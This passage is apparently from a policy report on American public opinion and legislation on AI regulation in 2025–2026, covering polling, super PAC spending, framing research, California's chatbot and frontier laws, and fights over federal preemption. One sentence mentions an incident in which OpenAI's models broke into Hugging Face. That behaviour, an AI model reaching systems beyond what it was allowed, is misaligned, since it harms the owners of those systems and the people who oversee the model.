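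The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and ran for Congress. According to Fortune (2026), his primary was the only race up to June in which both sides spent against each other. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June, and said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise reports that the industry's money made AI more visible to voters. A counter-campaign can apparently draw voters' attention to an issue that its funders want them to ignore.

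Some later advertising did refer to AI policy. Public First's advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, cited his apparent opposition to preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of "AI security and accountability". Both the state-power message and the choice of candidates were attempts to keep regulation from looking like a Democratic cause. On the other side, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. By The Intercept's count, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

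*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that the crypto and AI super PACs, which together spent $250 million, won the safe races but mostly backed losing candidates in the competitive ones. Public First called the outcome a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

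That reading gives the safety side too much credit. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Axios had noted earlier in the year that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the key results to anger about data centres, a local grievance about land and electricity that fits neither a story about a harmed child nor a warning about extinction. The midterms did not settle which framing of AI's harms survives an opposing campaign, because the opposing campaign was mostly about other issues.

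### When the issue becomes partisan

If Democrats and Republicans come to see AI rules as belonging to one party, framing may stop working on half the country. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested this on two other issues, offshore drilling and legal status for young immigrants, in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. They gave people strong or weak arguments, told some of them which side each party took, and described the parties as either close together or far apart. When the parties seemed close, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions.

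AI had not reached that point by the summer of 2026, though some signs pointed that way. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. A question that names two presidential candidates will always split people by party, so the comparison with other issues matters more than the size of the gap.

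Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want regulation, but the gap was not growing. In spring, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little, and in summer 80 and 58 per cent did. The parties have moved further apart in their trust in companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of 1 point. A message that attacks "AI companies" in general may therefore begin to sound Democratic, while one about a particular company's conduct may not.

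The table uses the two Annenberg surveys to compare party differences by type of harm. It shows the share of each party that expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Area | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 74% | 65% | 9 |
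| The economy | Spring | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Environmental protection | Summer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Concern about children and mental health divided the parties less than concern about jobs and the economy, which supports some campaigners' view that messages about personal harms work better across party lines. But the partisan gap was only 7 points smaller on children than on jobs, and each gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the difference could be partly chance. Most Republicans expected harm to children, but half also expected harm to jobs. The centre asked about each area only once, so these figures can't show whether concern about children stays less partisan as the parties take clearer positions.

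The small Clearer Thinking study found that worry about inequality was more common among progressives than among conservatives, but worry about concentrated power was not. If AI becomes more partisan, the effects of messages about power might therefore last longer than those of messages about income distribution, provided the messages about power don't become an argument about one party's donors.

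Data centres are an example of an AI issue becoming more prominent without becoming more partisan. In the Annenberg data, opposition to them rose between spring and summer from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans, even while a Republican president was promoting AI. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides by Public First published by ITIF, describes the fall in support since January as sharpest among Democrats. (This Public First is a polling firm that shares its name with the super PAC network.) The two sources may differ because they asked different questions over different months.

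## Which rules people support, and for which harms

Large majorities of Americans support rules on AI in polls, whether the rules concern children, work, big companies or the most capable models. The figures depend heavily on the question, and organisations that want regulation paid for many of the polls. Comparing support for two rules is therefore more informative within a single poll than across different polls, where a five-point gap means little.

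### Children and chatbots

The most useful recent comparison comes from Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, which asked the same voters about ten proposals covering several kinds of rule. It polled 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio between 19 and 22 October 2026, with a margin of error of 4.4 points in each state. Inquire didn't disclose in its memo who paid for the poll. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that each proposal won at least 73 per cent support in both states.

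| Proposal | Iowa | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 94% | 93% |
| Strengthen parental controls | 90% | 93% |
| Government safety testing before release | 85% | 87% |
| Chatbots must say that they are AI | 81% | 85% |
| Ban chatbot relationships with minors | 73–77% | 73–77% |
| Ban self-harm instructions | 73–77% | 73–77% |

Almost everyone wanted stronger parental controls, but the two bans scored lowest of the ten proposals, roughly 10 points below government testing of AI models. In these two states, then, a child-safety law is not always the easiest proposal to win support for.

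The low score for banning chatbots from giving self-harm instructions is odd, since hardly anyone thinks they should give them. Some voters may dislike the word "ban", or doubt that one would work. Others may fear, as ITIF does, that companies would block useful conversations about depression. Parental controls may be popular because they leave the decision to families, but that also makes them one of the weaker ways to change what companies build.

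In the Institute for Family Studies survey, too, more people wanted AI companies held liable for harms to children than opposed children having AI companions.

### Displaced workers and taxes on AI gains

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Only about half said so about promoting innovation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three.

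Protecting workers is a popular goal, but people who share it may want different measures, such as retraining, a jobs guarantee, limits on automation or more factories. They agree less when a pollster names a specific measure. In Blue Rose Research's March survey, for example, three times as many people wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs as wanted direct income support.

There is much less recent polling on taxing the gains from AI. The April 2026 survey for King's College London found majorities in favor of taxing companies that replace workers with AI, but its respondents were British. The three-country experiment on economic messages compared a warning about jobs with an optimistic message, and the main policy that drew more support after the warning was a tax on firms that use robots. Neither result shows how many Americans would support a tax on AI profits today.

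### Competition and ownership

In a July 2026 YouGov poll sponsored by the Little Tech Association, 68 per cent of Americans supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies. Most other questions on this subject measure distrust of companies and don't name a rule.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports one such poll, of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026. It was commissioned by an organisation that Alex Bores had just launched after losing his primary in June. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. But few people would side with the billionaires given that wording, and those who side with the public may want anything from a stronger regulator to a break-up of the companies.

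### Frontier oversight

Pollsters have asked far more often about rules for the most capable models. Four sets of results belong beside the Iowa and Ohio figures:

- Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026.
- The AI Policy Institute asked about formal government review as well as an off switch in its June poll of likely voters. NewsRadio WFLA's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) gives the results on review.
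- The Harris Poll and HarrisX surveyed voters for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported the result on 2 October.
- Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, published it.

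| Measure | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Government safety testing before release | 85% in Iowa, 87% in Ohio | Inquire, October 2026 |
| Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% | Harris, reported October 2026 |
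| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |
| Formal government review before wide release | 68% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Immediate pause until companies prove safety | Just under two-thirds | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |

In the same poll, support for an off switch was 18 points higher than support for formal review. Someone can want an off switch without deciding who should control it, but formal review clearly puts officials between a company and its customers. Review also divided the parties more, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans in favour, a gap of 12 points compared with 5 for the off switch.

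Support for a federal agency varies even more with what the poll asks. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new agency and a government-designed safety test. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and only 33 per cent included a new federal agency. Forty-eight per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 21 per cent chose AI companies and 17 per cent trusted none of the options. Navigator Research is a progressive polling project, so its message advice usually favours government action.

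These results are compatible, since a person may accept that a law needs an agency to enforce it and still trust outside experts more. Campaigners for an agency might gain support by saying that independent experts would run its tests, but their opponents can offer outside experts too. On 29 September, President Trump announced that AI companies would voluntarily accept third-party safety assessments instead of new federal rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, conducted just before the announcement, 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of those companies.

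Recent national polls provide less evidence on incident reporting, although Engagious's focus groups supported it along with its other proposals. International rules are more divisive. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported by Balara, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This is an obstacle to ControlAI's proposed treaty, although the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups mostly liked the idea.

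### When a question names a cost

The Iowa and Ohio poll also shows how much a question's wording can matter. Support for government testing before release was 85 and 87 per cent in the two states. But when voters had to choose between "reasonable" safety measures, even if America were not always first in the AI race, and putting innovation first with fewer rules, 67 per cent in each state chose the safety measures and about a quarter chose innovation. Republicans chose safety by only 50 to 39 per cent in Iowa and 56 to 38 per cent in Ohio.

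The drop of 18 to 20 points has more than one possible cause. The question that mentioned the AI race included a drawback, but it also included an attractive alternative and was about safety measures in general. To isolate the effect of the drawback, a pollster would have to ask everyone about testing and mention the AI race to a random half.

Mentioning a rule's drawbacks does not always reduce support for it. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Americans supported the independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll even if these slowed AI development. But people who want slower development would hardly see it as a drawback, and nearly eight in ten respondents in that poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In the Associated Press poll, 64 per cent thought it was moving too fast. Many more of Quinnipiac's respondents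 would see falling behind China as a drawback, since 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead. Many people would probably also see delayed medical advances as a drawback, since half of Navigator Research's respondents put health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful.

Support for rules also depends on the alternative a poll offers. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), 81 per cent of likely voters preferred guardrails, and only 6 to 8 per cent preferred no regulation. The institute surveyed 2,830 people in ten closely contested House districts in January and 3,969 in eight states, including Iowa and Ohio, in February. "No regulation" is an extreme position that few opponents of AI rules would defend in public. When Inquire instead offered "fewer rules" with a promise of innovation, three to four times as many people took the industry's side.

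### Specific measures and "more regulation"

People tend to support specific measures more than they support "more regulation". Sixty-six per cent of Navigator Research's respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less, but support for testing, independent standards and an off switch was around 20 points higher than support for more regulation. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups also preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

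Part of the difference comes from how pollsters word their questions. Some people asked whether they want "more" or "less" regulation think the present amount is about right, or don't know what it is. Someone who wrongly assumes that the government already tests AI models could support testing but see no need for more regulation. If a pollster asked her only about testing, she would count as a supporter.

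The word "regulation" probably matters too, because it suggests paperwork and bureaucrats, while "safety testing" names what the public would get. Americans have long opposed government in general more than its particular activities. The pollsters Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril described this in 1967, when many self-described conservatives supported popular federal programmes. In the Navigator Research poll, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. The partisan gap was much smaller for the off switch.

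People can also imagine a specific measure working. Some liberals in Engagious's focus groups doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them, and a vague promise to regulate doesn't address those doubts. But few survey questions mention who would pay for the tests or how long they would delay a product, so some of the extra support may disappear once people hear these details.

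Specific measures are not always more popular than "more regulation". Support for formal review, for example, was almost the same, at 68 per cent. People who want a rule can also disagree about which one. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how the federal government should handle AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. Forty-five per cent wanted mandatory disclosure, 38 per cent wanted a complete ban and 11 per cent wanted no rule. So 83 per cent wanted some rule, but neither option had a majority. This disagreement is hidden when respondents can support every proposal on a list, but a legislature has to pass a particular bill.

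### Whether people match harms to rules

The evidence favours the idea that a general unease about AI leads people to support almost any rule. People may instead support rules that match their specific worries. For example, a parent worried about chatbots would want age limits, and someone worried about catastrophe would want the government to license powerful models. No study has properly tested the two ideas against each other.

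Most people who want AI rules for children also want rules for powerful models, whichever harm worries them most. In Iowa, 90 per cent supported stronger parental controls and 85 per cent supported testing before release. Even if the 10 per cent who didn't support the controls and the 15 per cent who didn't support testing were entirely different people, 75 per cent supported both. In Ohio, the minimum was 80 per cent.

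People are also fairly uniform in their concern about different harms. Bryson Gillette described "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that work independently and perform as well as skilled people, and asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. Sixty-four per cent said this of systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, 63 per cent of a massive concentration of wealth and power, and 61 per cent of mass unemployment. For AI that far exceeds human ability, the figures were 66 per cent for both human extinction and a loss of control, and 65 per cent for the concentration of power. These small gaps are little evidence that people separate structural harms from catastrophic ones. However, the list did not include harm to children or relationships, and people who had read that critics warned of "significant risks" may have agreed with any risk listed afterwards.

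People's priorities differ when they have to choose. Most of Navigator Research's respondents were concerned about every item on its list, but 44 per cent put safety and security among their top two, while 35 per cent chose the economy and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content and dependence on AI. Safety and security covered scams as well as threats to humanity, so the 44 per cent doesn't measure how many people worry most about catastrophe.

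*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) related perceived risk to support for particular measures, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, people in the United States, or future generations. Average agreement was 3.9 for extinction, 4.4 for personal harm, 4.9 for harm to Americans and 5.1 for harm to future generations.

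Although the averages differed, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined all four into one reliable scale. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. They then tested how well this scale predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, including systems smarter than humans, controlling for age, gender, income, education, politics, exposure to AI and trust.

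Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. A person one standard deviation higher on the risk scale (about 1.6 points) was 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans, or roughly 0.8 and 1.0 points on the 1-to-7 scales.

Trust mattered less. People who trusted AI systems were less supportive of both measures, and those who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing development. Those who trusted the government to regulate were somewhat more supportive of both measures, but only when the researchers held the other kinds of trust constant. Without those controls, trust in government had almost no relationship with support, because people who trust the government also tend to trust the companies.

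This fits the idea of general unease but doesn't establish it. Because Bullock and colleagues averaged the four risks, their results can't show whether fear of extinction is more closely linked to support for bans than fear of personal harm is. They also didn't ask about age limits, licensing or testing. Some people agree with most statements in any survey, which would make perceived risk and support look more closely related than they are. The scale for slowing AI partly corrects for this habit because it included a statement against regulation. The scale for bans had no such statement, which may explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI.

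Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, come closer to comparing kinds of harm. They analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, conducted in June 2023 for the federal government's press office. About 90 per cent of respondents thought there should be legal requirements for AI. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which answers help to predict which others, and estimated the strength of each link from the data.

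Fear of uncontrollable AI was closely linked to how strict people wanted the law to be. The network found that 48 per cent of those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable considered the European Union's planned AI rules too weak, compared with 17 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. But this fear explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements at all.

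Respondents who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, explained why in their own words. The survey team coded the answers, and Cremaschi and colleagues grouped them into themes, including lost jobs, loss of control, misuse, and data and misinformation. None of the themes explained a measurable share of the variation in support for legal requirements, so people who mentioned jobs were about as likely to want a law as people who mentioned loss of control.

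That is the most direct evidence against matching, but it is limited because 90 per cent of respondents favoured legal requirements. Only about 150 people opposed them, too few to show much of a pattern. The question was also about law in general, and people who fear for their jobs might still want a different law from those who fear an AI takeover.

Both studies report correlations from 2023 surveys, so they can't show whether worry makes people want rules, whether wanting rules makes people more willing to report worry, or whether a general distrust of technology produces both. The surveys also predate most of the news about teenagers and chatbots, and the hacking incidents of 2026, so people may now have more definite views about which rule suits which danger. Bullock and colleagues call for experiments to establish the causes. They cite one by Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko, in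 which framing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. This suggests that a structural framing can increase support for AI regulation, at least among part of the public.

### Framings and rules compared

The table matches each family of rules with the framing that has the best evidence. High support in the second column doesn't mean the framing caused it.

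| Rules | Current support | Framing with the best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety and companion chatbots | 90–93% for parental controls; 73–77% for banning chatbot relationships with minors (Iowa and Ohio, October 2026) | Personal: harm to children | MaxDiff ranking and an experiment on candidates' positions; no experiment on messages |
| Help for workers and taxes on AI gains | About 80% call protecting workers extremely or very important (September 2026) | Structural: lost jobs and lower wages | Randomised experiments, with clearer effects on a robot tax than on redistribution |
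| Competition and ownership | 68% for using existing antitrust laws against tech companies (July 2026) | Structural, with a named company that harmed customers or competed unfairly | Randomised experiments on antitrust, not on AI rules |
| Frontier oversight | 85–87% for testing before release (Iowa and Ohio, October 2026); 68% for formal review (June 2026) | Catastrophic risk, with a real incident as the example | Dial tests without a control group |

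## Whether concern about personal harm carries over to frontier oversight

Most Americans who want rules on children's chatbots say they also want rules on powerful models, so a campaign about children could advance frontier oversight without changing many minds about it. To do so, the campaign would have to turn outrage over a child's death into laws that also apply to frontier developers. Campaigners who expect this are counting on carry-over, which happens when support for rules on the harm named in a message spreads to rules on other AI risks.

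### From a child's death to a frontier rule

Trippenbach and colleagues describe how concern about personal harm could lead to frontier oversight. Stories about chatbots and children first make AI more important to voters. This concern adds to worries about work, misinformation or mental health, because people don't see AI as a single problem with a single solution. Legislators who hear complaints from many groups at once have a reason to act, and their rules can cover more than the harm that started the outrage. After suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, a legislature could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency and whistleblower protections. These rules could also apply to a model that might help someone build a weapon, and a regulator that had spent two years auditing chatbots would have staff and legal powers it could use on more dangerous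 systems.

The paper uses environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting agenda, as a way of thinking about AI, not a forecast. The example supports only part of the argument. American laws on air, water and endangered species are separate, each with its own standards, and concern about smog did not protect wildlife. Air and water do share a regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency. Similarly, a campaign about children might lead to an AI regulator long before it leads to any rules for frontier models.

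Some child-safety advocates also expect concern about personal harm to carry over to frontier oversight. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares AI models to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before parents can buy them. He also says the subject of children brought safety into a debate that had been about beating China. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers regulating how companies build products to regulating harms, because it can deal with risks nobody has thought of yet. A duty to look for dangers before release could cover many that an age limit would not, because an age limit only regulates who may use a chatbot.

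Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries about a patchwork of laws for different risks. He would ideally have federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies, with risks to children covered as one part of those rules.

### The prediction that it stops at age limits

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns about everyday harms could end with age restrictions or symbolic bans. Voters who hear that their legislature has acted on AI may stop asking for more, and legislators can say they have dealt with it. Companies have reason to encourage such limited measures if the proposed rules cost them little.

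Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a letter in which bereaved families made a similar complaint about chatbot bills, objecting to proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". They preferred a bill with criminal penalties for companies that expose children to sexual content through chatbots. The main alternative, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relied on "family accounts" through which parents control a child's use. If even bereaved parents have to fight to keep duties on companies in a children's bill, those duties are unlikely to extend to frontier models on their own.

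If concern about personal harm carries over to frontier oversight, we would expect child-safety laws to include duties such as testing and audits, and sponsors of frontier bills to appeal to concern about children. If it doesn't, we would expect child-safety laws to contain mostly age limits, warnings and parental controls, and frontier bills to stall or depend on other arguments.

### Stories about one person

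Research on television news gives a possible reason why concern about personal harm might not carry over to frontier oversight. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic reports, which are about a particular person or event, such as one homeless mother, from thematic reports, which describe a general condition, such as the national poverty rate. In his experiments, people watched one kind of report and then said who was responsible for causing and solving the problem. Those who watched episodic reports on poverty tended to hold poor people responsible, while those who watched thematic reports were more likely to name society or the government.

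Iyengar did not find this for every issue. The type of report made little difference for unemployment, because viewers blamed the economy or the government either way.

Later studies only partly support the advice to avoid individual stories. Kimberly Gross (2008) gave people a newspaper column against mandatory minimum prison sentences, about either one prisoner's case or the general problem. The general version was more persuasive overall, but the individual case produced more sympathy, which moved readers towards the columnist's view. Lene Aarøe (2011) studied opinion on a Danish restriction on bringing foreign spouses into the country. She found that episodic stories had a stronger effect than thematic ones when they provoked intense emotion, and a weaker effect when they did not. A teenager's suicide provokes intense emotion, so these studies give campaigners some reason to use such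 stories.

By Iyengar's account, a report about Adam Raine would lead viewers to blame his parents or to see his death as the result of his own troubles. Many Americans also blame the company. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults in which 90 per cent agreed that families should be able to sue an AI company whose products contributed to harms such as a child's suicide. But a lawsuit punishes one company after the harm, and someone can support the right to sue without wanting the government to test AI models.

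Iyengar's distinction between episodic and thematic stories differs from the one between personal and structural harms. A story about one laid-off accountant is an episodic account of a structural harm, while figures on how many teenagers confide in chatbots are a thematic account of a personal one. The account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, the part of the Engagious script that made catastrophic risk believable, is also episodic. If episodic stories make people look for one culprit, frontier campaigners who use that incident have the same problem as child-safety campaigners.

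### Two California laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of companion chatbots | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
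| Main harms covered | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content involving minors | Disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Tell users that they are talking to an AI; keep a protocol for suicidal users; remind minors every three hours to take a break | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers |
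| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people the violation injured | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Final vote in the state Senate | 33–3 | 29–8 |

Neither SB 243 nor SB 53 requires an independent audit or approval before release, and their duties hardly overlap. Both require companies to report to the state, but the reports cover different harms because each law defines its own. SB 243 requires yearly figures on crisis referrals, while SB 53 requires reports of incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would ordinarily fall outside SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on a "single incident", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so even 60 separate suicides would not meet it.

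The arguments for the two laws also differed. The chatbot bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, campaigned alongside Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer. SB 53 grew out of an older dispute over SB 1047, a frontier bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, a month before Setzer's death became international news. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over SB 1047 also helps explain why later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California's effort to pass a frontier law therefore began before the public concern about chatbots, though that concern may have made the final votes easier.

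At least 22 of California's 40 state senators must have voted for both bills, which shows that legislators can support rules on both subjects. But Democrats hold a large majority in the legislature, and many of them would probably have voted for both bills in any year.

A third California bill comes closest to supporting the carry-over argument. The original version of AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, would have required companies to have their models audited for safety. Transformer reports that Common Sense Media lobbied for that version, but the legislature weakened the bill and Newsom then vetoed it. An early draft of SB 243 also required third-party audits, which legislators later removed. Concern about children put audits on the agenda, but neither audit requirement became law.

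### What other legislatures passed

Chatbot laws have spread to states that have no frontier law. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports new laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. Most chatbot bills that year required disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, limited sexual content, banned simulated romance with children, and required a response to users in crisis. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier laws.

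This pattern fits the prediction that concern about children does not extend to frontier oversight, but it also has a simpler explanation. The main frontier developers already have to follow California's law, so legislators in other states gain little by writing their own, whereas every state has children who use chatbots and so has a reason to regulate them.

The children's bills in Congress contain mostly the same kinds of measures. In August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Cruz-Schatz CHATBOT Act, along with bills on children's AI privacy and AI toys (*Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The chatbot part of the House's main children's package, *H.R. 7757* (2026), has sections on prohibited statements, disclosure and company policies, but none on testing or audits.

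There are some signs of carry-over. According to the Office of Sen. John Curtis, the children's privacy bill includes protections for whistleblowers who expose harmful practices. Whistleblower protections are also on Trippenbach and colleagues' list of measures, though this bill concerns children's data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also works on frontier rules, endorsed the CHATBOT Act in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of support* (2026). Its president praised the bill's approach of designing AI systems for children with safety in mind "from the start". Groups that care most about frontier models may gain allies by supporting children's bills, even if those bills don't affect frontier models.

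The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore fits neither prediction well. Most child-safety laws contain the narrow measures that sceptics expected, but they did not satisfy legislators enough to prevent frontier laws, which three states enacted over the same period.

### Child safety as the exception to preemption

The debates over child safety and frontier AI have affected each other most in the fight over preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. To win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading advocate of children's online safety, Senator Ted Cruz agreed to a shorter ban that exempted some state child safety laws. Blackburn accepted the deal but then withdrew her support, saying the exemption would not protect children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

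Child-safety groups had campaigned hard against the proposed ban on state AI laws. James Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, argued in the group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that it would leave "families to fend for themselves". Less than three months after the vote, Newsom signed SB 53, which the House's version of the ban would have blocked. This is probably the best example so far of carry-over, because concern about children helped to protect the states' power to regulate frontier models. But governors and many others also opposed the ban, and the vote might have gone the same way without the children's groups.

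Supporters of preemption seem to have learned from the defeat, and they have offered to leave state child safety laws alone. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told officials to draft a national framework that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that the White House's March 2026 recommendations also left states the power to protect children. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and, in return, pass federal protections including the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital copies of people.

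The draft Great American AI Act, released that month by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, shows what such an exception could mean for frontier models. The draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that state laws on companion chatbots would have survived, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois might have been replaced by federal rules. If voters oppose preemption mainly because of children, an exception for children could remove most of the opposition to overriding state frontier laws.

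That did not happen in June. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, said the draft traded away "existing and future child safety" laws, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's reading. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on advanced AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed preemption partly because states had done more on child safety, according to ArcaMax. Steinhauser, a frontier safety advocate, was therefore using child safety to defend the states' powers over AI in general.

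A similar dispute over the House children's package ended in a compromise. The National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) attacked the March version for stripping states of power. The Washington Times (2026) reports that by June negotiators had agreed on a federal floor, meaning minimum standards that states could exceed. The frontier bills before Congress in December take the same approach to state laws. Children's advocates may have made this approach normal, or both groups may have been responding to the same public dislike of preemption.

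### How pollsters asked about preemption

Polls on preemption give very different results depending on whether the question mentions children. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, ran three of the polls below with YouGov. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* describes an earlier poll for Common Sense Media. Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports the June 2025 poll, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports the November one. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a poll by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group.

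| Date and sponsor | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Common Sense Media | Protecting young people online, or generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth | 86% to 7% |
| June 2025, Institute for Family Studies | A law to "block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support |
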